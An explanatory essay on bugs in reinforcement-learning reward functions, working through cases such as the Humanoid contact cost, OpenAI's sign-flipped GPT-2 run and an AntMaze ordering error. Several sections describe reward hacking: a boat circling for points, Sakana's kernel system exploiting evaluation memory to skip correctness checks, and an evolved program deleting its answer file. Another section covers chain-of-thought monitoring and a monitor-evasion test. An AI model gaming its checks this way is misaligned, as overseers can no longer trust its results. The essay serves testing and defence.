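# Catching Implementation Bugs in Reward and Cost Functions

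## What is an implementation bug in a reward or cost function?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts, a program called the reward function gives its behavior a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that the number tends to go up. People usually write the reward function as ordinary code, and they make mistakes in it as they do in any other code. An implementation bug in a reward function is a difference between what the code computes and what its written specification says it should compute.

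A bug in a reward function sets the wrong target for training. Training then optimizes for that target until the computing budget runs out, usually without crashing. A bug in a payroll program, by contrast, eventually comes to light because an employee complains about a wrong paycheck.

### Policy, reward, cost and return

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for testing trained agents, uses the example of a spaceship that has to land on a planet. At each step the agent observes its position, its angle, how fast it is turning and whether its legs touch the ground. It then fires the main engine, the left thruster or the right thruster, or does nothing. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy and is usually a neural network. The reward function takes the state before the action, the action and the state after it, and returns one number. In symbols,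 it is R: S × A × S → ℝ, where S is the set of possible states and A is the set of possible actions.

Training aims at the return, which is the total reward over a whole attempt (an "episode"). Many algorithms count later rewards for a little less, multiplying by a factor γ just under 1 for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training or planning tries to lower a cost function's value, rather than raise it, or to keep it under a limit. A cost can stand alone, such as total fuel use kept under a limit, or it can be a penalty term inside a reward. Most costs in robot rewards are penalty terms.

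In an invented example, landing adds 100 to the return, each step with an engine on subtracts 1, and γ is 1. A policy that lands after 20 steps of firing has a return of 80, and one that needs 35 steps has a return of 65, so training favors the first. If a programmer types a plus where the specification has a minus, the returns become 120 and 135, and the best policy keeps an engine on until just before the time limit and lands at the last moment. The reward curve still rises throughout training, as it would with the correct sign.

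### The Humanoid, from intention to behavior

Real reward functions have more terms than that, though not always many more. One example is the reward for the Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot in Gymnasium, a free library of training environments that the Farama Foundation maintains as the successor to OpenAI's Gym. A physics simulator called MuJoCo computes how the robot's body moves. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* says that hundreds, if not thousands, of academic papers use this family of environments, and that the robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic. The lack of realism hardly matters for studying reward bugs, and the Humanoid is useful for this because its reward is short and its documentation and bug reports are public.

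An objective starts as something people want. Here they want the robot to "walk forward as fast as possible without falling over". To train anything, they have to turn the wish into a specification. On the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page for version 5, the current one, it is this:

reward = healthy_reward + forward_reward − ctrl_cost − contact_cost

By default, healthy_reward is 5 for every step in which the robot is "healthy", meaning only that its torso height is between 1.0 and 2.0. The forward_reward is 1.25 times the forward speed. The ctrl_cost is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the 17 numbers that the agent sends to the joints, and discourages violent movement. The contact_cost is 0.0000005 times the squared contact forces on the body, and is capped ("clamped"), presumably so that one hard crash cannot outweigh the other terms.

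The formula includes choices that the wish did not specify, such as the number 1.25. A robot that stands still collects 5 per step, and walking at one meter per second adds only 1.25, so four fifths of the positive reward at that speed is for staying upright. Whether that fairly represents "as fast as possible" is debatable, but the debate is about the specification, not the code.

Next a programmer writes the formula in Python. The code then needs positions and forces from the simulator, the length of a time step, and the weights from a settings file. Code that is correct line by line can still compute the wrong number if these inputs are wrong. In the GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users found that the contact forces read zero under MuJoCo 2.0, so the Humanoid's reward differed between simulator versions. One user asked whether this was intentional. It makes sense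 to count such a fault as an implementation bug, because training uses only the number that the running program outputs.

Finally, the behavior an agent learns can also differ from what the reward was meant to teach, even when the reward is correct. Agents rewarded for reaching a coin in a platform game learned instead to run to the end of the level, because the coin had always been there during training.

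An implementation bug arises after the specification is written, in the code or the data it uses. If the code correctly implements a formula that does not capture what the designers wanted, the fault is a specification flaw.

### One step by hand

The Humanoid simulator advances five frames of 0.003 seconds between actions, so one step lasts 0.015 seconds. Suppose the robot moves forward 0.015 meters in one step, a speed of 1 meter per second. Each of the 17 torque commands is 0.2, about half the maximum the joints accept in one direction. The squared contact forces add up to 1,000,000, and the torso is at a healthy height.

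| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| healthy_reward | fixed bonus | +5 |
| forward_reward | 1.25 × 1 | +1.25 |
| ctrl_cost | 0.1 × 17 × 0.2² | −0.068 |
| contact_cost | 0.0000005 × 1,000,000 | −0.5 |
| **reward** | | **5.682** |

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 simulated seconds. A robot that repeated this step throughout would have an undiscounted return of 5,682. If the contact forces wrongly read zero, the reward for the step becomes 6.182 and the return becomes 6,182. A person watching the training log would most likely conclude that the robot was walking slightly better.

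### The boat that went in circles

A well-known example of a faulty reward involves no reported implementation bug. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way down the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

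The game counted points as designed. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race. The specification was, in effect, "maximize the game's score", and the code did that. The mistake was choosing that specification, so this is a specification flaw.

DeepMind (2020) classifies the episode a little differently, as reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". Potential-based shaping assigns a number, called a potential, to every state and rewards the agent by the change in that number from one state to the next. Going round a loop then adds no reward overall, because the gains and losses cancel. The targets in the lagoon, however, gave new rewards on every lap. In Clark and Amodei's account,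 the targets were how the game kept score and nobody added them as hints, so "shaping" fits only loosely. On either account, the repair would be a different formula, and correcting a line of code would not help.

Suppose instead that the team had specified a reward for distance covered along the course, and a programmer had connected the game's score by mistake. The boat would circle in the same lagoon for the same points, but this time the cause would be an implementation bug. The code would also be the same, so nobody could tell the two cases apart without knowing the specification.

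In either version, the boat earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, which is usually called "reward hacking." The term describes the behavior, whatever its cause. Some bugs don't lead to reward hacking. For example, a contact cost stuck at zero removes a small penalty, and the robot may walk much as before.

Tampering, in which an agent interferes with the machinery that computes or stores the reward, is also different from an implementation bug. For example, a boat agent might find a way to write a large number into the memory where the game keeps its score. It would then collect reward it had not earned, even if the scoring rule were sensible and the scoring code perfect. The boundary is a bit blurry in practice, since an agent that can overwrite its score is probably exploiting a bug somewhere. But that bug is in the software around the reward function, so tests of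 the reward function itself would miss it.

This distinction matters for testing because a test compares reward code with some statement of what the code should do. Thorough tests of the CoastRunners score would have passed, and the boat would still have kept circling.

### When the specification is missing or wrong

All of this assumes that a specification exists. OpenAI Gym's *Humanoid V1*, a wiki page for an early version of the robot, has an entry for the reward that reads "The reward is given for ... To be completed". At the top of the page, the editors invite contributors to fill the gaps with hints from two source files.

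If a contributor had written the specification by copying the reward formula from the code, the two would agree perfectly, errors included, and comparing them could never reveal a bug. Without an independent statement of what the code should compute, "bug" has no clear meaning, and users can only complain about behavior that surprises them. Often they are right. In earlier versions, the Humanoid could collect its healthy bonus while unhealthy, which the Farama Foundation lists among the bugs it has fixed. Even without a written formula, a user could have objected because of the word "healthy" in a variable name. Many real specifications are likewise scattered across variable names, comments and older versions, and people piece them together when something looks wrong.

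A written formula can be wrong as well, and the Humanoid's contact cost seems to be a case. On the version 5 page, the formula applies the clamp to the squared force and multiplies by the weight afterwards. The default range of the clamp has no lower limit and an upper limit of 10. For the step worked above, the order makes a large difference:

```
weight, then clamp:  min(0.0000005 × 1,000,000, 10) = 0.5
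clamp, then weight:  0.0000005 × min(1,000,000, 10) = 0.000005
```

If the code applies the clamp first, the contact cost can never exceed 0.000005, a millionth of the healthy bonus, and deleting the term would have no detectable effect on any experiment. If it applies the weight first, the cost reaches its maximum of 10, twice the healthy bonus, when the squared forces reach 20 million. The reward for the step is 6.181995 with the clamp first and 5.682 with the weight first.

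Nearly all the other evidence suggests that the weight should be applied before the clipping. The table of settings on the same page describes the range as a clamp on the contact_cost term, which already includes the weight. The Farama Foundation's earlier *Humanoid* page, for version 4, gives the cost as the weighted sum clipped to the range. In Gym's *Humanoid*, the documentation from before the Farama Foundation took over, the cost is the smaller of 10 and 0.5 × 0.000001 × the summed squared force. According to the version history, version 5 restored the contact cost with the defaults of version 3. A limit of 10 also makes little sense for an unweighted sum that runs into the millions. Very probably, the code applies the weight first and the formula on the current page is a mistake. Reading the code can settle what it computes, but the older pages are better evidence of what it should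 compute.

A tester who trusted the current formula would report a bug in correct code. Changing the code to match the formula would then nearly eliminate the contact penalty.

The version 5 page has a similar error, giving the frame time as both 0.001 and 0.003 seconds in the same sentence. Code that used 0.001 would treat a step as lasting 0.005 seconds, triple the robot's calculated speed, and give a forward reward of 3.75 instead of 1.25 in the worked step. Both older pages define forward speed as the position before the action minus the position after it. The next lines on both pages say that walking forward earns a positive reward, but the formula gives a negative speed for it, so code written from the formula would reward the robot for walking backward.

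An ambiguity is harder to spot than these slips, which readers can catch because the text contradicts itself. The tables of actions describe the 17 numbers as torques in newton meters. However, the early wiki page lists a "gear" for every joint, from 25 in the arms to 300 in one of the hip directions, and MuJoCo multiplies the command by the gear. A command of 0.2 produces 5 newton meters at an elbow and 60 at the hip, but the control cost is 0.004 for each. If the cost is meant to discourage large actions, as on the current page, the code is right. If it is meant to discourage large forces, as the wording of the older pages suggests, the code assigns the same cost to two torques whose squares differ by a factor of 144.

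A mismatch between code and documentation, then, proves that at least one of them is wrong. Which one is a matter for judgment.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. For the step worked through above, the oracle was arithmetic on a few round numbers. For many programs, though, nobody can specify exactly what the correct output would be. Software researchers have discussed this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, since at least 1982. Gross and colleagues raise it for trained policies, but it also applies to reward functions.

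In a running simulation, the contact term is calculated from 78 numbers: three forces and three torques for each of 13 body parts. This makes it hard to tell by eye whether the Humanoid's reward midway through a stumble should be 4.9 or 3.1. A tester can catch typing errors by recalculating the term in separate code and comparing the results. But the second calculation will repeat any misreading of the formula. For example, someone who trusted the version 5 page would expect 6.181995 for the worked step and mark the probably correct 5.682 as a failure.

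A tester without the formula is even worse off, because they can't look up how much forward speed should offset a hard footfall. Somebody chose the weight of 0.0000005, and even the designers would probably struggle to defend it against a value twice as large.

Testers can use the reward as a rough measure of how well a policy does, but they can judge the reward itself only against the designers' intentions, which were never in a form that a program could check.

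People usually do know how the rewards for two steps should compare. For example, if the robot hits the ground harder and all else stays equal, its reward should not go up. A step and its mirror image, with left and right swapped, should get the same reward. Testers call such statements metamorphic relations and can check them without knowing the right reward for either step.

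## Which reward bugs have been documented, and what did the agents do?

A few public accounts of reward bugs explain what the code should have done, what it did instead, and how the agent behaved as a result. Far more often, developers noted the fix in a changelog, and nobody published a comparison of agents trained before and after it. The clearest full account concerns a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 with the sign of its reward reversed.

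### A reversed sign

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set out to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Human labelers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The team used these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which text people would pick. They then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

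The score alone is a poor target, because some strings score well and mean nothing. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on a sentiment score with no other constraint, it produced runs of words like "easily easily easily". The intended reward therefore has a second term, the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's outputs drift from those of the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − b · log( π(y|x) / p(y|x) )

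Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The model being trained gives the continuation a probability of π(y|x), and the original model gives it p(y|x). The logarithm is large when the first probability is much higher than the second, and b sets how heavily this is penalized.

Ziegler and colleagues report that a refactor, a reorganization of code that is supposed to leave its results unchanged, introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The resulting model wrote natural language with the most negative sentiment it could produce. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive, so the model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the passage it had to continue. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem when it had finished.

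Their account is one paragraph long, without code or samples, and it is puzzling at first because, if the bug reversed both terms of the formula, the model should have earned reward for moving away from natural language. The explanation below is a reconstruction that starts from the goal of correct training.

For a single passage, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p(y) )

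Define another set of probabilities, q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = b · log(q(y)/p(y)) + b · log Z. Putting this into J leaves

J = b · log Z − b Σ π(y) log( π(y) / q(y) )

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from q, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals q. The best policy is therefore q, which is proportional to p·exp(r/b) and so shifts the original model's probabilities toward high-scoring text.

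If a bug negates all of J, q becomes the worst policy, and training gains by getting as far from it as possible. The optimum is to put all the probability on the continuation with the largest value of b · log(1/p(y)) − r(y). The first term is much larger than the second, so the optimal output is gibberish. GPT-2 builds text from 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), and the continuations were 24 tokens long. If the original model gives each token in a string a probability of 1 in 50,257, then log(1/p) for the string is about 260. With b at 0.25, that adds 65 points of reward. The reward model's scores had a variance of 1 on ordinary text, so the choice between happy and sad text would change the reward by a few points at most.

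If the bug negates r and leaves the penalty alone, the optimum is proportional to p·exp(−r/b). Fluent text still has the advantage, and within fluent text the lowest scores now win. This matches what the researchers saw. Their remark about two flipped signs fits as well, if one of the sign changes applied to the whole reward and the other to the penalty inside it:

```
intended:  r − b·log(π/p)
buggy:     −( r + b·log(π/p) )  =  −r − b·log(π/p)
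```

The first change alone would have produced gibberish, but the second reversed it for the penalty only. Other faulty lines of code could have had the same effect. But the text stayed fluent, so almost certainly only r, not the penalty, ended up with the wrong sign.

An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Say the original model writes pleasant text 30% of the time, neutral text 69% and explicit text 1%, and that the scores are 2, 0 and −2. With b at 0.25 and r negated, the weights are:

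```
pleasant:  0.30 × exp(−2/0.25)  =  0.30 × 0.000335  =   0.0001
neutral:   0.69 × exp(0)        =  0.69 × 1         =   0.69
explicit:  0.01 × exp(2/0.25)   =  0.01 × 2981      =  29.81
```

Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities after training.

| Text | Original model | Score r | Trained correctly | Trained with r negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant | 30% | 2 | 99.9% | almost 0 |
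| neutral | 69% | 0 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| explicit | 1% | −2 | almost 0 | 97.7% |

The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Shifting all the probability onto a kind of text that the original model writes 1% of the time produces a drift of log 100, or 4.6 units. In their normal sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted b so that the model would drift by 10 units, which is enough to reach text that the original model would write once in about 22,000 attempts. If the buggy run had the same setting, it is not surprising that innocent passages didn't prevent the behavior.

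The labelers' sound work made the bug's effect worse. They rated explicit text lowest of all, which trained the reward model to penalize it heavily, and the flipped sign turned that penalty into a reward. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line. A labeler with such a mechanism could have stopped the run, so labelers were presumably looking at the output while the researchers slept. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the bug in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent evidence, but there is little reason to doubt people who describe their own mistake. The bug lasted for one training run, and its effect on behavior is as well established as any in this literature.

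### Forces that read zero

The errors in the Gym and Gymnasium robots lasted for years, and their effects are much harder to determine. The rewards for the Humanoid and the Ant, a four-legged robot from the same family, are supposed to include a penalty for hard contact with the ground. After an upgrade to version 2.0 of the MuJoCo simulator, the contact forces read zero.

A user found the problem by looking at the Ant's observations, and reported on GitHub that the last 84 of the 111, which hold the contact forces, were always zero. The user could tell this was wrong without knowing the correct forces, because the ground must exert some force on a robot standing on it.

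A maintainer closed a similar GitHub question, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, as a duplicate of an older one. A user objected that contact forces are part of the reward function and should stay the same across versions of the simulator, and others agreed. In February 2022, JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran the Ant for 10 million steps with random actions and never got a nonzero value in any of the 84 contact-force entries. A run of a million steps with MuJoCo 1.5 then gave values between −1 and 1 in most of them, which confirms the fault. For version 3 of the Humanoid and earlier, the Farama Foundation still advises people who need contact forces to use an older release of the library that connects Python to MuJoCo.

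It is unknown whether any robot walked differently as a result. In the original GitHub discussion, one participant asked if papers that had used the affected versions could be trusted. Another replied that comparing their results with results from older simulators was pointless, but that comparing two algorithms on the same version was as valid as ever. Another concern was that algorithm Y might beat algorithm X with the forces missing, even though X was better with them present. None of the participants reported an experiment to find out. Such an experiment would have been hard to interpret, because the zeros removed both information from the agent's observations and a penalty from its reward, and either could have caused a change in gait.

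Version 4 of the Humanoid had a related bug. The contact forces could now be nonzero, but the contact_cost term in the reward was always 0. The Farama Foundation lists this as a bug in one place and elsewhere says that version 4 "removed" the cost, so the change may have been deliberate. It is still an implementation bug by the definition used here, because the version 4 documentation described a contact cost that the code did not apply. According to Farama's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, the version 4 robots arrived with Gym 0.24, and the corrected version 5 shipped with Gymnasium 1.0.0 on October 8, 2024. The bug was in circulation for roughly two years.

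When the maintainers prepared version 4 of the MuJoCo Ant environment, they compared agents trained with and without contact forces. The agents with forces appeared to do worse, so the maintainers switched the forces off by default. In Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of a GitHub discussion from December 2022, a user pointed out that the two groups had different reward functions, because only the reward for the group with forces included the contact cost. The maintainer who replied accepted the criticism, called the original justification wrong and apologized.

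Such a comparison can mislead because a robot that moves in exactly the same way can get a lower return if the reward now subtracts something, as in the worked Humanoid example. Learning whether a reward bug changes behavior requires training agents under each reward, then either scoring them all with the same reward or measuring something physical, such as speed or the force of footfalls.

### A bonus for falling over

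With the default settings, the bug that gave the Humanoid its healthy bonus while it was unhealthy can add only one undeserved bonus of 5 per episode. The episode ends as soon as the Humanoid becomes unhealthy, so the error affects only the step in which the robot falls.

The Farama Foundation nevertheless states that the correction led to faster learning. Its announcement of version 5 gives no figure for this and refers readers to a GitHub issue for details. It also mentions a 5 to 7% gain in training speed, but that appears to come from removing observations that were always zero rather than from the reward correction. A small effect on learning speed seems possible, because early in training a robot may fall after 20 steps, and the stray bonus of 5 is then about 5% of what it has earned from staying up. The final gait would probably be the same, because a robot that stays upright for a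 full episode collects 5,000 in healthy bonuses, and an extra 5 is trivial compared with that.

Errors in the logged reward terms also made these bugs harder to investigate. Gymnasium returns the separate terms alongside the total so that users can inspect them, but the entry for the control cost sometimes contained the contact cost and sometimes left out the weight. The Farama Foundation fixed this too. The errors did not affect training, which uses only the total, but they could easily have misled someone checking the total by adding up its parts.

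### A goal that moved too soon

In AntMaze, from the companion library Gymnasium-Robotics, an Ant has to find its way through a maze to a goal. One setting, continuing_task, keeps the episode going after the Ant arrives and gives it a new goal somewhere else. The code should have computed the reward before moving the goal, but it moved the goal first. The Ant was then no longer at the goal when the code computed the reward, so the reward was zero for the whole episode even if the Ant had reached the goal.

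Each line may have been correct by itself, and the only mistake was the order of the lines. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*, the maze environments first appeared on January 9, 2023, and a fix followed on September 18, after someone opened an issue about the bug. The bug therefore lasted about eight months at most.

The release notes do not describe any agent trained on this reward, but the effect follows from the code. If every episode gives zero reward, every policy has the same return, so an Ant would learn nothing about the maze. The bug is hard to spot from the reward curve because an untrained Ant almost never reaches the goal, so the correct reward would also be almost always zero at first. A researcher may well blame the difficulty of the maze or the learning algorithm. Placing the Ant on the goal by hand and checking the reward would have exposed the error in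 one step.

### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a bug that did not involve a formula. Recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of bad intent. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, training can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good score, which makes the text worse evidence of how the model reached its answer. Some developers therefore do not pass the chain of thought to the code that computes the reward.

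In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that it does not train against chains of thought, with two exceptions. One was a filter on some of the example transcripts that the model learned from. The other was a technical error that let the reward code see the chains of thought in a number of training environments. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of STEM tasks. In some cases, the code that saw the reasoning included preference models, which are networks trained to predict what people would prefer.

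The fault was in the code's input, so the scoring rule itself may have been correct. A tester who recalculated the reward from the same input would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic does not explain how it discovered the error. It checks its environments before training and reports that this caught many problems but not all of them. The error affected the training of at least three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

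The effect on the models is suspected and no more. Anthropic calls it plausible that the error had some influence on the model's ability to reason without showing it, or to keep a secret while working. Two of the company's measurements bear on this:

- In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview.
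- When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase of it, the model did just as well. Whatever helped it was in the plain meaning of the words, and there was no sign of a private code.

The first result is only weak evidence of an effect from the bug, because Mythos Preview is far more capable than its predecessors, and that alone could explain the rise. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, also had the bug, so comparing the two cannot isolate the bug's effect. The second result is more reassuring, but it covers only mathematics, which makes up at most a small part of the affected episodes.

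Redwood Research, an outside organization, criticizes Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and counts this as at least the second independent error of its kind. An earlier error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in far fewer episodes (less than 0.01%), most of them near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after that error, and that someone could have noticed the later one in Opus or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work. It proposes simple tests, such as changing the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes.

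The critics are nevertheless cautious about the consequences. One guesses that Anthropic's models do put less of their reasoning into writing than OpenAI's, largely because of training, but that these accidents are not the main cause. The critic suspects the main cause is that the models do not separate their thinking from their answers very sharply, so training pressure on the answers also affects the thinking. A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether the models control their written reasoning better in software engineering than in the three affected areas. A difference would not be conclusive, since the tasks differ in other ways, but it would be better evidence than a comparison between models.

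### Kernels that skipped the check

Sakana AI built the AI CUDA Engineer to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A language model proposes many versions of a kernel, evaluation code tests them, and the system builds on the best ones. This is a search rather than training in the usual sense, because the language model's parameters need not change. But the evaluation code has the same role as a reward function, and a bug in it has the same kind of consequence.

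Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had achieved speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders who tried to confirm them could not. The evaluation should have given credit for speed only if the kernel computed the right result. By February 24, 2025, the company had issued a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), admitting that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this let a kernel skip the correctness test entirely. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, credits the discovery to a Twitter user who had looked through some of the kernels. The exploit's effect is beyond doubt because anyone could run the bogus kernels.

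The company's brief statement does not explain how the exploit worked. A weakness in KernelBench, a public benchmark for the same kind of task, suggests one possibility. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench runs a reference kernel, known to be correct, before the kernel under test. The reference kernel leaves its result in the processor's memory. If the second kernel is given the same block of memory, it can return the contents without computing anything, and the evaluation will find a perfect match. Running the two in the opposite order, or clearing the memory in between, would prevent this.

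KernelBench also accepted kernels with more ordinary errors, because it tested them on random numbers without varying the data's shape or layout in memory. One accepted kernel read beyond the end of its data whenever it had more parallel threads than values to add up. Using more varied tests and some checking by hand, the same study found that KernelBench overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. An optimizer that keeps whatever passes will collect such false positives even if nobody intends to cheat, since a kernel that skips necessary work is often faster.

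Whether this is an implementation bug depends on the specification, as with the CoastRunners boat. If KernelBench was supposed to accept only correct kernels, accepting an incorrect one is a bug. If it was supposed to accept any kernel that agrees with the reference on a fixed kind of random input, the code was correct and the specification was too weak. The memory exploit is more clearly a bug, because no sensible specification would let a kernel pass by using an answer that another program had computed. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) introduced robust-kbench, a stricter set of tests that varies the inputs and initial states for each task.

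### What the famous lists contain

People who write about reward hacking often draw on lists of "specification gaming", which means much the same thing. DeepMind's 2020 article, which discusses the boat, accompanied one such list with dozens of entries, but most of the well-known ones are not reward bugs.

In one of DeepMind's examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. As far as anyone has reported, the code measured the height correctly. This is a specification flaw because the designers rewarded a quantity that usually, but not always, accompanies stacking.

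In another example, a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The coding error was in the simulated physics, not the reward function, which correctly rewarded forward movement.

A third type appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), which collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection. One program was supposed to repair a faulty sorting routine and was scored on whether the numbers in its output were in order. It returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. The check worked as written, but the specification omitted the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Another evolved program deleted the file with the expected answers. This is tampering, but it worked only because the evaluation code did not treat a missing file as a failure,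 which could reasonably be called a bug too.

Most lists of these cases don't give enough information to sort them. An entry is typically a sentence or two about what the agent did, chosen because it is surprising or funny. To call a case an implementation bug, one has to identify the specification that the code violated. This is easy for the OpenAI sign flip because the paper gives the formula. For many older anecdotes, no written specification survives, and perhaps none ever existed.

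### The bugs that nobody writes up

Nikanjam and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021). They examined 761 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues about programs built with four popular frameworks, including OpenAI Gym. They sorted the faults into a taxonomy and asked 19 developers and researchers whether it matched their experience. Many of the faults concern the training loop rather than the reward, such as failing to reset the environment after an episode or exploring too little.

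They also built DRLinter, a tool that looks for such faults in source code without running it. To test it, they planted faults in 15 small programs, and the tool detected faults in all of them. The result is more encouraging for structural errors than for reward errors. Anyone who knows that a program should contain a reset can see from the code that it is missing, but a plus sign in place of a minus sign is still valid code, and a tool can identify it as wrong only by checking it against the specification.

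Five years later, the taxonomy is mainly of historical interest, but its source material, like that of every such collection, is biased toward bugs with obvious symptoms. People write to a forum when their program crashes or their agent fails to learn. Someone whose Humanoid walks well despite a contact cost of zero has no reason to post.

Engineers who train robots suggest that reward errors are common. In *AGILE*, which describes a workflow for training humanoid robots, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) write that people often discover incorrect reward terms only after costly training runs. Their tasks have rewards with 9 to 22 terms, and each run takes 6 to 25 hours on one graphics processor, so a wrong sign could occur in many places and take hours to show up. They give no count or examples of such errors, presumably because the engineers fixed the term, restarted the run and had no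 reason to publish anything.

The sign flip also nearly went unreported. Ziegler and colleagues wrote about it because the output was fluent and appalling. They note that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. If it had, the team would have found a useless model in the morning, corrected the line and most likely never mentioned it.

Less striking reward bugs get at most a line in a changelog. In April 2026, the Farama Foundation corrected Gymnasium's NormalizeReward wrapper, which rescales rewards during training. The version for running many environments at once had behaved differently from the single-environment version. The release notes contain one line about the fix, with no estimate of how many agents had trained on the wrong rewards or whether any of them behaved differently. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often reward bugs change behavior, since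 they are usually published because the change was striking.

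## When does a reward bug change behavior, and when is it harmless?

Before training an agent, you can use algebra to determine whether some reward bugs will change its behavior. Training favors policies with higher returns, so a bug that changes the returns but not their order doesn't change which policy is best.

### Scaling and constants

Suppose a programmer accidentally multiplies the whole reward by 100. Every return becomes 100 times as large, so the same policy still has the highest return. Any positive factor preserves the ranking of policies, but a negative factor reverses it, as OpenAI's flipped sign did.

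The factor has to apply to every term. If it multiplied only the Humanoid's forward_reward, walking at 1 meter per second would earn 125 per step against 5 for staying upright, and sprinting might become worth the risk of a fall. Doubling a language model's reward score but not its KL penalty has the same effect as halving b, so the model drifts further from the original. Many training algorithms adjust the policy in proportion to the reward, so a factor of 100 can make training fail even when it applies to every term and leaves the best policy unchanged.

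Adding a constant to every step's reward is riskier. If an error subtracts 6 per step from the Humanoid's reward, the step worked out earlier yields −0.318 instead of 5.682, and 1,000 such steps add up to −318. A robot that falls after 20 steps gets a total of about −6, so the best policy is now to fall over at once. If every episode ran for 1,000 steps whatever the robot did, the error would subtract 6,000 from every return and the ranking of policies would not change. With discounting, a constant c adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode of T steps, so it is harmless if the agent cannot influence T.

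### Potentials, and a missing discount factor

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless changes. Their theorem concerns potential-based shaping, which came up earlier with the CoastRunners boat. Whatever numbers Φ the designers choose as the states' potentials, adding the following term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes which policy is best:

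F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reason is that nearly everything cancels when the terms are added up over an episode of T steps:

```
     [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)]
 + γ [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)]
 + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

 = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on down the sum. The starting term, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does next. In an endless episode, the final term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

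Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based terms remain the only safe additions even if they must be safe under just a much smaller set of rules about how actions lead to new states.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress along the way. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the progress reward again on each lap. A potential-based reward would have given the agent no net reward for a full lap.

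A small coding error can bring the loop back. Take two states with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, let γ be 0.9, and suppose a programmer leaves γ out of the shaping term. For a trip from A to B and back to A, the discounted totals are:

```
correct:    (0.9×10 − 0) + 0.9×(0.9×0 − 10)  =   9 − 9  =  0
γ omitted:  (10 − 0)     + 0.9×(0 − 10)      =  10 − 9  =  1
```

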